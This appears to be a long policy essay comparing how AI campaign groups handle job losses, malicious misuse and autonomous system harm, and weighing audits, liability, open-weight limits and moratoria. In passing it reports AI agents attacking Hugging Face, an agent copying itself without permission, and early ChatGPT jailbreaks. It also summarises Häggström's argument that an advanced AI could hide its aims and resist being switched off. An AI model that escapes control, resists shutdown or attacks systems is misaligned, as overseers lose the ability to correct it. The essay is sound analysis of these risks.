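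Child-safety campaigners also start with harms that have already happened, often to particular families. The Digital Citizens Alliance runs an AI campaign that relies on social media's record. It recounts the death of Gavin Guffey, a 17-year-old whom blackmailers had found through Instagram, and argues that AI systems are even less transparent than the software that led them to him. His death didn't involve a chatbot. Many parents already believe that companies conceal how dangerous their products are, and the campaign extends that belief to AI. Parents can act on such a story without waiting for statistics, but it is hard to campaign this way on a harm that has no identifiable victims yet.

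The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, tries not to choose its campaigns in response to the news. It first looks at whether existing tools, such as privacy lawsuits, would deal with a problem, and it wants any new protection fitted to "the actual problem—not just to the latest outrage". If legislators worry that AI will worsen privacy violations, EFF would rather have a privacy law that covers all corporate surveillance than one about AI. This approach suits an organisation that depends on members who joined to defend privacy and free expression, but it may make the group look uninterested in AI harms that it thinks a general law would prevent.

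The consumer group Public Citizen instead asks whether the harm has already happened. Branch (2025) told a House committee on the group's behalf that AI's harms are "no longer speculative" and listed deepfakes in elections, child abuse images, discrimination, workplace surveillance and fraud.

That test would exclude most of what worries the Future of Life Institute. People who work on existential risk usually rely on experts to judge how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people would mean 80 million expected deaths, far more than anyone could attribute to AI's present harms. But that figure depends almost entirely on the 1%, which nobody can measure. Donors influenced by effective altruism also ask whether a problem is tractable and whether others are neglecting it, so they are less likely to fund a harm once it becomes popular. Popularity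 makes a harm more attractive, however, to a group that relies on small donations.

A group may use expert judgement to set its goals but not to choose its public message. In one public appeal, the Future of Life Institute warns readers that AI companies "want to replace you" at work, and mentions biological weapons and extinction only afterwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that a surge of popular anger at AI companies then gave safety advocates a new opportunity. By adding jobs to its message, the institute can reach people the older strategy left out.

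Funders can influence priorities more directly. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, used its grants to steer the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People away from fighting lynching and towards education in the 1920s and early 1930s. She called private funders' use of financial leverage to influence a movement organisation's agenda "movement capture". It is hard to tell whether funders have similarly steered AI groups, because donors mostly choose groups that already agree with them. The Future of Life Institute had been working on existential risk for years when the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave it several hundred million dollars in 2021. The gift didn't change its cause, but freed it from having to please a large membership, as SAG-AFTRA must.

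### Two groups that changed their agendas in 2026

In September 2026, news events and political openings changed what two established groups said about AI. One was Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group best known for campaigns against facial recognition. In *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024), its director, Evan Greer, called a Senate plan for AI "pathetic" on discrimination, civil rights and similar issues. A year later, the group opposed a ban on state AI laws for much the same reasons in an email to supporters. On 14 September 2026, after a week in which the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, it published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. Greer now warned of harm from swarms of AI agents and called unregulated AI an "existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself".

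In keeping with the group's older concerns, Greer wanted companies held accountable for harm they had already done, and rules that would neither undermine open-source models nor entrench the largest firms. This was a single statement prompted by one week's news, and two days earlier the group was publicising a campaign against surveillance in Lowe's and Home Depot shops. The group's leaders had become willing to describe AI as a possible threat to humanity, but the statement doesn't show that its staff were spending their time differently.

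Food & Water Watch has campaigned on both the harms of data centres and the risk of human extinction from AI. In June 2026 it organised a letter from more than 500 groups asking Congress to halt new data centres, mainly because of energy, pollution, water and electricity prices. The letter also mentioned lost jobs and "economic concentration", according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*. An earlier letter from 230 groups had done the same, according to Maruccia's *Over 230 environmental groups across the US are asking Congress to halt*. Neither report mentions extinction. Food & Water Watch's later petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, told supporters that leading scientists saw a greater than 10% chance of AI "wiping out humanity". It asked Congress to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI.

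The petition supports a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Its draft message describes the bill as "to be introduced soon", so the group must have written it before they unveiled the full text on 23 September (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The change therefore came about two months before the group's best-known call to halt advanced AI, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), which was published on 13 November. Schlosberg and Jones named Anthropic among the companies whose work they say threatens the economy, democracy and the planet, and Food & Water Watch filed the article under "Data Centers".

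Public opinion alone can't explain why an environmental group took up superintelligence, because the group could already win supporters by opposing data centres, without warning about extinction. Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election* cites a poll in which support for having a data centre near one's home fell from 43% in August 2025 to 21% the following spring.

The news clearly influenced Food & Water Watch. The group wrote its petition within about a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and the petition quotes several people at AI companies. The group also had a political opportunity. It had backed Sanders's bill on data centres in March, so it already had an ally in Congress when he turned to superintelligence. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an October opinion piece in Common Dreams from a partner organisation,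 called the two demands together a "golden opportunity" for Democrats in the midterm elections. After the elections, Food & Water Watch told donors that a "Blue Wave" had opened Congress's doors.

The new demand was also close to what the group already wanted. *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (The Progressive, 2026), by a group of social justice campaigners, points out that training the largest models requires land, permits, water and enormous amounts of electricity, and therefore calls for a moratorium on new facilities for that purpose. A group that knows how to oppose a building could pursue this without learning much about how AI models work. Carpenter's gatekeepers chose autonomous weapons for a similar reason.

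Food & Water Watch has so far added superintelligence to its concerns without giving up its original aims. On 5 November it publicised a letter from more than 160 groups against data centres on public land (Gladstone, 2026, *160+ Groups to Congress*). On 30 November, *Food & Water Watch's Promise to You* (DiFelice, 2026) still described the group as advocating a moratorium on AI data centres, and the group's appeal for donations that day was for the fight against them. If donations begin to depend on its campaigning about superintelligence, the group will have a stronger reason to prioritise it over water.

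Other environmentalists used the same news to seek support for their campaign but rejected its framing of AI's dangers. WKAR's *Environmentalists renew call for action on data center regulations* (2026) describes campaigners in Michigan who responded to growing worry about AI safety by asking legislators to pause new data centres. Kendell Joseph, a software engineer who spoke at the event, said that arguing over whether AI will destroy humanity or solve all its problems was a distraction from pressing issues.

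### Does talk of catastrophe serve AI companies?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies profit from warnings about their own products. A system that might end the world must be very powerful, which interests investors and customers. Its developers can also claim that only they are competent to control it, and expensive safety rules would hurt their smaller rivals most. On this view, a campaign group that repeats the warnings gives the companies free marketing. When AI companies published a letter warning of cyberattacks, Public Citizen described a public relations machine "working overtime" and argued that any threat serious enough for urgent government action also justifies binding rules on the companies.

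Statements by AI company leaders in September 2026 gave both sides of the argument new evidence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace". He warned that within a year an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could end with AI "taking over the entire internet", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed the same day.

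A public request to slow down is an odd way to sell a product, and it won the companies no obvious favours. Links' *The silent bomb* reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, refused to recall Congress and that President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Some of the people giving the warnings had also made personal sacrifices. Coxon had resigned from his job, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "This is not a marketing stunt."

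A sincere warning can still be profitable. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, said publicly that AI developers do believe their technology could cause extinction. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible developers would otherwise get there first, according to Common Dreams. The fear of less responsible rivals gives a company a moral reason to do what already makes it money. Amodei's proposals also left the companies with much of the control. According to Links, he wanted independent evaluators inside laboratories, a common standards body and an international agreement that included China. If all the leading companies slow down together, none of them falls behind the others. Representative Ro Khanna said the essay did not go "nearly far enough" and called for legal liability.

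The companies' political record is better evidence than their tone. Common Dreams reports that the industry was spending huge amounts on lobbying and campaigns to prevent stronger restrictions. In a letter asking for a pause, Sanders quoted earlier promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop development under certain conditions, and accused them of betraying those commitments. The lobbying shows that much of the industry was still working against rules that would have obliged it to act on the warnings when they were at their loudest. But it comes from many firms and investors, so it can't show what any one executive believes.

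Campaigners can also use AI leaders' warnings against their companies. Food & Water Watch quoted Altman and Amodei to its supporters as admissions, then described the companies' leaders as the "exact same people" who had been recklessly developing AI and ruining communities with data centres. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill the group supports would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years and the forced dissolution of companies, which its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". No company would choose to promote such a bill, but several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

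Whether talk of catastrophe helps the companies depends largely on the remedy campaigners propose. A demand that government trust the leading laboratories to set their own pace would suit them very well. A ban would not suit them, but in September the Los Angeles Times gave the bill proposing one little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. By October, Food & Water Watch's partner organisation was complaining that a White House meeting with company chiefs had produced only promises of voluntary self-regulation.

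## Can the harms of AI be explained within one framework?

When an organisation adds a second AI harm to its campaign, as Food & Water Watch did in 2026, its supporters may wonder how the two are related. Several writers have offered general answers, but these differ. Some want one list that includes every harm. Others want to replace the division between near-term and long-term concerns with several finer distinctions. A bolder claim is that the harms have a common cause, or that some of them cause others. The most modest proposal is that people need only agree on what to do and can keep their own reasons.

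Labour displacement, malicious misuse and autonomous system harm are a hard test for all of these ideas because they arise in different ways. A program that replaces a translator is usually working as its makers intended, and her employer has probably broken no law. A chatbot that writes a fraudster's emails is also working well, but a criminal is using it. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment is doing something nobody authorised.

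### One list for every harm

Some of the most thorough lists of AI risks combine earlier lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier classifications and builds a taxonomy and a public database from them. The taxonomy sorts risks by subject, with separate headings for misuse, socioeconomic harm and failures of AI systems. It also sorts them by cause, including whether a human or an AI system acted and whether the harm was deliberate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, has three broad headings, with cyberattacks under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and lost work under systemic risks.

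Both classifications have a place for all three test harms, which helps a regulator check the headings for harms her agency has overlooked. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate schemes for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps that nobody monitors. A common list makes such gaps easier to find.

A list of AI risks doesn't set priorities. Kasirzadeh points out that people use the word "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. A list can therefore put "insufficient testing" next to "loss of control", although one may lead to the other. Counting how many papers mention each entry isn't a way to rank them either, since that measures researchers' interest and not the size of the harm. A campaigner for warehouse workers and a campaigner against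 biological weapons could each find their concern on the list without changing what they work on.

Even classifying harms by intent can be difficult. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, and describes a path to it that begins when AI displaces human labour. An employer who replaces 200 clerks with software does so on purpose, but she doesn't intend the wider loss of control her decision might contribute to. Whether the harm counts as deliberate therefore depends on how much of the chain of events one includes.

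### Finer distinctions in place of two camps

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several things at once. One author it cites defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. The paper instead proposes four dimensions, each a matter of degree: capabilities (how capable the AI is), impacts (how far into the future its effects reach), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large the harm could be).

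The table rates a mild and an extreme version of each test harm on these dimensions. The last row is the kind of case that Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect. Many of the ratings are debatable.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An illustrator loses clients to an image generator | Current | Immediate | High | Low |
| Most people lose the power to bargain over pay | Much more advanced | Lasting | Low | Very high |
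| A fraudster imitates a relative's voice | Current | Immediate | High | Low |
| Terrorists make a new pathogen with AI's help | Disputed | Lasting | Low | Very high |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's systems | Current | Immediate | High | Moderate |
| Humans permanently lose control of AI | Much more advanced | Lasting | Low | Very high |
| Hiring software shuts a group out of good jobs for a generation | Current | Lasting | Moderate | High |

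Labour displacement, misuse and harm from autonomous systems each have a version that most people would call near-term and another they would call long-term. The hiring software fits neither label, because current systems cause the harm but it could last for decades. If the community splits into two camps, neither may work on such problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone say this is why they mostly work on cases like this.

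The four dimensions also help people see what they disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, disputed Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether working on the problem now was important and could achieve anything.

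Bristow and colleagues add many more questions that divide people, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Two people can agree on one of these and disagree on the next. Bristow and colleagues see a political benefit in this, because when opinions don't fall into two blocs, more people can act as "surprising validators", who help one group understand another's views. A union official who takes loss of control seriously may persuade members who would ignore the same warning from a technology executive.

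Bristow and colleagues still see differences between the two communities. People in AI safety generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Safety researchers tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, and ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. Suppose a foundation can either protect 1,000 benefit claimants from false accusations of fraud or slightly reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Its trustees could agree on where both harms belong in the table and still vote differently.

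### Power, competition and weak accountability as common causes

The AI Now Institute sums up its political diagnosis as "a fight about power, not progress". It argues that a few companies control information and infrastructure, and use them against workers, customers and citizens. It uses this argument to connect grievances about software that sets pay and prices from personal data, data centres that raise energy costs, and the cuts that Elon Musk's team made to American government agencies in the name of efficiency.

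Some people who fear extinction accept much of this diagnosis. They argue that it hardly matters politically whether today's models are crude imitators or close to superintelligence, because either way a few companies impose risks on everybody else without asking, and people need to curb those companies. Even a crude system could cause a catastrophe if a government gave it a role in launching nuclear weapons.

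A campaign about power would still have to choose between harms. The AI Now Institute complains that the best-known accounts of AI risk concern either "technically framed bias" or existential risk, and that both are often remote from people's material lives. It wants campaigners to prioritize wages, prices and public services. A safety researcher could fully agree with the institute about corporate power and still object to the low priority it gives existential risk.

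Concentrated power also explains some harms better than others. It helps explain who profits from labour displacement, but not why it happens. If a thousand small firms sold equally good translation software, translators would lose work just as quickly, and perhaps more quickly because the software would be cheaper. Concentration might actually reduce malicious misuse. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a fraudster, but nobody can cut him off once he has downloaded a copy.

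Competition is another candidate, and Bristow and colleagues think that both communities worry about it. Developers release models early because rivals might release theirs first, employers automate because their competitors have, and armies build autonomous weapons because other armies do. But the remedies for competition and concentration can conflict. Breaking up the leading companies would create more competitors, while an agreement among them to slow down could protect their dominance. Campaigners who all oppose the AI companies may therefore support conflicting policies.

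A cause this broad may also explain very little. Competition between companies gives people cheap televisions as well as badly tested chatbots, so it can't by itself account for the harm. A useful version of this explanation would make testable predictions, such as that developers test less when a rival is about to release a model, or that AI causes fewer accidents where courts make developers pay for damage.

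Bristow and colleagues also mention weak accountability. This fits a biased hiring tool very well, since the rejected applicant often can't find out who was responsible. It fits fraud less well, because fraud is already a crime and the difficulty is catching the criminal. It hardly fits a lawful redundancy. The translator may want a say in her employer's decision, but he has broken no rule that she could hold him to account for.

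Political and economic causes do not fully explain why AI is hard to control. Häggström makes a technical argument that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. It might also hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had presented a convincing plan for preventing this. If he is right, even a careful public laboratory with no rivals and full accountability to the public could lose control of a system it built.

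Bad institutions may explain why people take the risk of building such a system, since a well-governed society would arguably wait until it knew how to control it. But the risk exists because of the technical problem of control. A campaigner who wants to stop a project may need only the institutional explanation, but an engineer who wants to make the system safe has to understand the technical problem.

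Häggström himself favours a technical common cause, which he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users had learned to get around the measures meant to stop it from producing racist slurs or recipes for methamphetamine. Alexander concluded that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs, and that until they did, neither the people who wanted less racist AI nor those who feared "murderbots" would get what they wanted. This lack of control accounts for autonomous system harm and some misuse, but not for labour displacement, because a perfectly obedient AI would be even more useful to an employer as a replacement for the translator.

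### From lost work to lost political influence

Harms can also be connected because one leads to another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how ordinary automation could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They start from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Citizens can vote, strike and boycott, but governments also depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The argument then has roughly six steps:

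1. Employers replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and easy to copy, and because those who refuse lose business to those who don't. People then have less reason to train for the work that remains.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Pay has made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century, and that share would fall towards zero.
3. Workers lose bargaining power, because a strike can't stop a business that runs without the strikers.
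4. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and much less on taxes from people's pay.
5. Governments also need fewer human officials, police officers and soldiers, who have always been able to refuse an order.
6. Governments can then ignore citizens at little cost to themselves, even if elections continue. Meanwhile AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the earlier steps.

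Kulveit and colleagues rely on an analogy with "rentier states" to connect taxes to political influence. These states get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their governments tax citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so they have less need to listen to anybody else.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps through government payments, but no longer have much say in how the economy develops. In the worse one, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities. Growth could look healthy until quite late. In a simple model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages wouldn't show that their theory was wrong.

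*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which draws on a similar scenario, recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues think that meeting those needs through government payments would only move the problem. If citizens lived on payments from the state, they would have lost their economic influence over it, and the state would have gained economic power over them.

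This account covers labour displacement very well, but it has little to do with malicious misuse. Its relation to autonomous system harm is easy to misunderstand, because humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that better techniques for making AI obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

The link between economic usefulness and political influence is the least certain part of the argument. Norway has stayed a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, although it was already a stable one when the oil was found. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still need plenty of other citizens to work and pay taxes. No state has ever been able to do without its people, so history can't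 show what such a state would do. The argument is therefore plausible but very hard to test.

### Small disruptions and a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh connects present harms to catastrophe differently. She contrasts "decisive" existential risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming event, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

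Her main illustration is a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes and propaganda have destroyed trust, surveillance has weakened democracy, and criminals have broken into countless household devices. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and because nobody knows what to believe, governments can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

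All three test harms appear in this story. Labour displacement helps weaken society, and malicious misuse causes the final shock. Autonomous system harm plays a smaller part, as errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Kasirzadeh concludes that it is a mistake to treat social and existential risks as separate, and she wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms build up as to superintelligence.

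Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. The world did recover from the pandemic's disruption. She doesn't estimate how likely her scenario is, or say how much disruption would be too much, but calls for simulations and better monitoring to find out.

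The accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues both describe gradual harm, but they predict different things. Kasirzadeh describes a breakdown of institutions that everybody can see. Under the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could lose influence even while the economy booms and public services are excellent. An official watching for blackouts and bank failures might therefore miss it entirely.

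Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they depict society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

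The criticism is a little unfair, because both accounts include resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their wealth to weaken any opposition. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. But resistance always fails in both accounts, and neither shows that it must. The residents who have blocked data centres since 2024 are a small example of the opposition that Jedlička has in mind. But he presents his historical cases as analogies, so they don't show that opposition would be strong enough.

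If either gradual account is right, somebody who cares only about extinction should also care about job losses or disinformation, but only where these could contribute to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that some social harms couldn't. A faulty fraud detector that ruins a few thousand claimants may never threaten civilisation. Campaigners who want to help those claimants for their own sake would gain little from a framework in which present harms matter only because they could lead to something worse.

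### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also act together without settling any of this. In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on a particular action but not on the principles behind it. Neighbours might all vote to protect a wood, for example, though one loves birds, another fears floods and a third wants to keep up the price of her house.

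In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted people with near-term and long-term concerns to cooperate on particular measures while still disagreeing about which concern mattered more. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they thought AI policy was still flexible but might not remain so as people's views and governments' plans became fixed.

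A law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents could attract this kind of agreement. Fraud investigators might support it because they would learn how criminals use the models, and safety researchers because they would learn when a system had evaded its controls. A union might support it because the reports would cover failures of workplace software. But a lawful redundancy isn't an incident, so the law would do nothing about labour displacement, which is the union's main concern.

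Stix and Maas call such an agreement a "stopgap", most suitable when action is urgent and the deeper argument is far from settled. Anyone who thinks AI policy can wait has no reason to accept it. They also warn that a badly written agreement may commit nobody to anything. For example, almost everyone could endorse a statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", including developers who don't intend to change what they do.

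Differences about probability also return once people decide how strict a measure should be. Under Huw Price's rule, a precaution is justified when the probability of disaster exceeds the precaution's cost as a share of the damage. Suppose one campaigner puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%. Both should accept a precaution that costs a hundred-thousandth as much as the disaster would. If it costs a thousandth as much, only the first should accept it. They could therefore agree on a cheap safety audit but not on a long pause, unless the second had another reason to want one.

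The law's supporters never agreed on which harms are worse, and that disagreement resurfaces when money is short. An agency that can investigate only half of the incidents reported to it has to choose between a chatbot that endangered a child and an agent that copied itself without permission.

### A common opponent

Häggström thinks that AI ethics and AI safety should unite against the accelerationists. Accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, believe that the greatest danger is too much caution, because it would delay or prevent the benefits of AI. Häggström considers the ethics and safety communities natural allies because both want developers to take risks seriously and proceed carefully. He kept this conclusion when he published the essay as a book chapter in 2026.

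Häggström also suggests how safety advocates could make the alliance easier. Many of them have argued for reducing existential risk because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He still thinks that argument is sound, but he no longer likes to use it in public and would rather say that AI could kill everyone now alive within years. This removes one moral disagreement, because it doesn't require people to care about those who may live a million years from now, but it doesn't help with someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

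People have proposed the other possible alliances too. In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark on whether existential risk from AI was real. Häggström counts LeCun as an accelerationist and Mitchell as part of the ethics side. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists because both communities grew out of the same futurist movements. Torres predicts that safety advocates will join the race to build superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control it.

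Häggström admits that some evidence supports Torres. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction and continued their race to develop AI. But he accuses Torres and Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, of making the quarrel worse. When they quoted Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of bias with the threat from smarter machines, they left out his remark that people needed to confront bias urgently.

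Torres's prediction matters most for labour displacement. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, some safety advocates might welcome systems that could do all human work. The translator would still have as much to lose as before, so the alliance could end once those advocates got what they wanted.

Malicious misuse divides the groups differently again. Many safety advocates want to restrict powerful models that anyone can download, because criminals could remove the safeguards. LeCun has long defended open models, and so has Fight for the Future, which campaigns against facial recognition and has little else in common with him. If a legislature proposed such a restriction, some civil rights campaigners would join the accelerationists in opposing it.

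## Do remedies for one harm help with the others?

Campaigners recommend several policies, including a limit on downloadable models, to people with quite different fears about AI, and these people do sometimes want the same law. But a law acts on a harm in a particular way, so a rule that stops a fraudster may do nothing to help a translator who has lost work to AI.

### Six measures and three harms

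Some proposals aim to make developers more careful. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July 2026, calls for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to fund an institute that could make developers submit their most powerful models for evaluation. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser also recommends protecting whistleblowers and expanding unemployment insurance. Since its 2023 pause letter, the Future of Life Institute has wanted to make developers liable for harm. Unions have mostly tried to limit AI through their contracts. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, the journalist Brian Merchant said that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, probably couldn't say clearly what AI policy the organization wanted.

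Other proposals limit what developers can build or release. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and change the model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that nobody can revoke or update weights after their release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models.

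Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a list of protections. Its critics include people who fear superintelligence (the blog post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*) and people who want more AI (the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New AI Model Shows How a Data Center Moratorium Puts Every American*). PauseAI US, a sister group of PauseAI, wants to stop the training of more powerful models.

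| Measure | Labour displacement | Malicious misuse | Autonomous system harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of frontier models | No effect. A safe model can still replace a clerk, so Sanders covers jobs in a separate clause. | Helps. Anthropic wants tests to show before release whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. | Helps. The institute that Asterisk recommends could check whether an agent evades its controls. |
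| Developer liability | No effect. A lawful redundancy gives nobody a claim. Understanding AI describes unions bargaining over contracts instead. | Helps a little. Developers would take more care, but Microsoft and its co-signatories admit that altered copies are hard to trace. | Helps with moderate damage. The Future of Life Institute supports liability, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. |
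| Limits on releasing weights | Mixed. Fewer employers could run cheap AI, but Microsoft expects the gains to go to fewer companies. | Helps with new models. Axios reports Amodei's argument that nobody can recall released weights. | Little effect. Axios reports that OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. |
| Moratorium on data centres | Little direct effect. Employers keep the AI they have, and *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* prefers direct help for workers. | Little effect, or harm. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance fears that defenders would fall behind foreign attackers. | May help briefly. Asterisk expects much of the construction to move abroad. |
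| Pause on frontier training | Helps with future losses. PauseAI US counts actors and artists among its supporters, but employers could keep using existing models. | Helps if everyone stops. Otherwise open-weight developers may catch up, as a comment on *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* warns. | Helps if researchers use the time. PauseAI US wants no stronger models until people know what they are doing. |
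| Worker protections or income support | Helps. Asterisk recommends more unemployment insurance, which replaces some lost pay. | No effect, unless the protections cover whistleblowers, as Asterisk recommends. | Little effect. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state payments lose economic influence. |

The claim that everyone wants the same policies is weakest for labour displacement. Audits, liability and limits on model weights deal with models that misbehave or reach the wrong people, but AI seldom puts people out of work in either of those ways. Unemployment insurance can help people who lose their jobs, but it doesn't prevent cyberattacks.

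### Limits on open-weight models

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces both the benefits and the risks of open models to the fact that anyone can get them. The signatories of Microsoft's letter argue that open weights let a business keep control of its data, change supplier, and build on an advanced model without paying frontier prices. They expect the resulting competition to spread the gains from AI. They also think defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

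Amodei replied three days later (Willison, 2026), addressing cases where defenders can't keep up. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If so, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker. Amodei thinks tests before release should settle the question, and denies wanting to ban open weights as a category.

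Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps, and Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. The letter warns against leaving AI "in the hands of a few providers", but its other signatories include Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, which are major providers themselves.

Some independent evidence suggests that open weights spread control. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Solaiman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI had declined sharply as unaffiliated developers, community organisations and, in 2025, Chinese companies gained ground. But downloads don't measure income, and the count leaves out closed models. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face.

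If the United States banned the release of weights for new frontier models, a fraudster could still use the model he already had or download a Chinese one. Sophisticated attackers would also find a way to get advanced capabilities, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. The ban would mainly stop less skilled people from getting abilities that no open model yet has. That gain is narrow, but it could be the most important one against biological weapons. Meanwhile, a hospital that runs a model on its own computers to protect patients' records would have to keep using an old model or trust an outside company with them. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers think restrictions may favour the large AI companies.

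A risk threshold would make the conflict less severe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends defining which risks are unacceptable and allowing openness where people can manage the risk, so that most models would stay available. For biological weapons, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests starting with the physical steps an attacker has to take. For example, governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Such a rule would work about as well whether models were open or closed, and it would give no AI company more power. The same approach isn't available for cyberattacks, which have no laboratory stage to control.

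The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence for either side. It shows that closed models can be dangerous too, as Nvidia argues, but OpenAI could at least shut down its own agents.

### A moratorium on data centres

A data-centre moratorium slows AI only indirectly. Limiting buildings is meant to limit computing power, which is meant to limit what models can do, and each step can fail.

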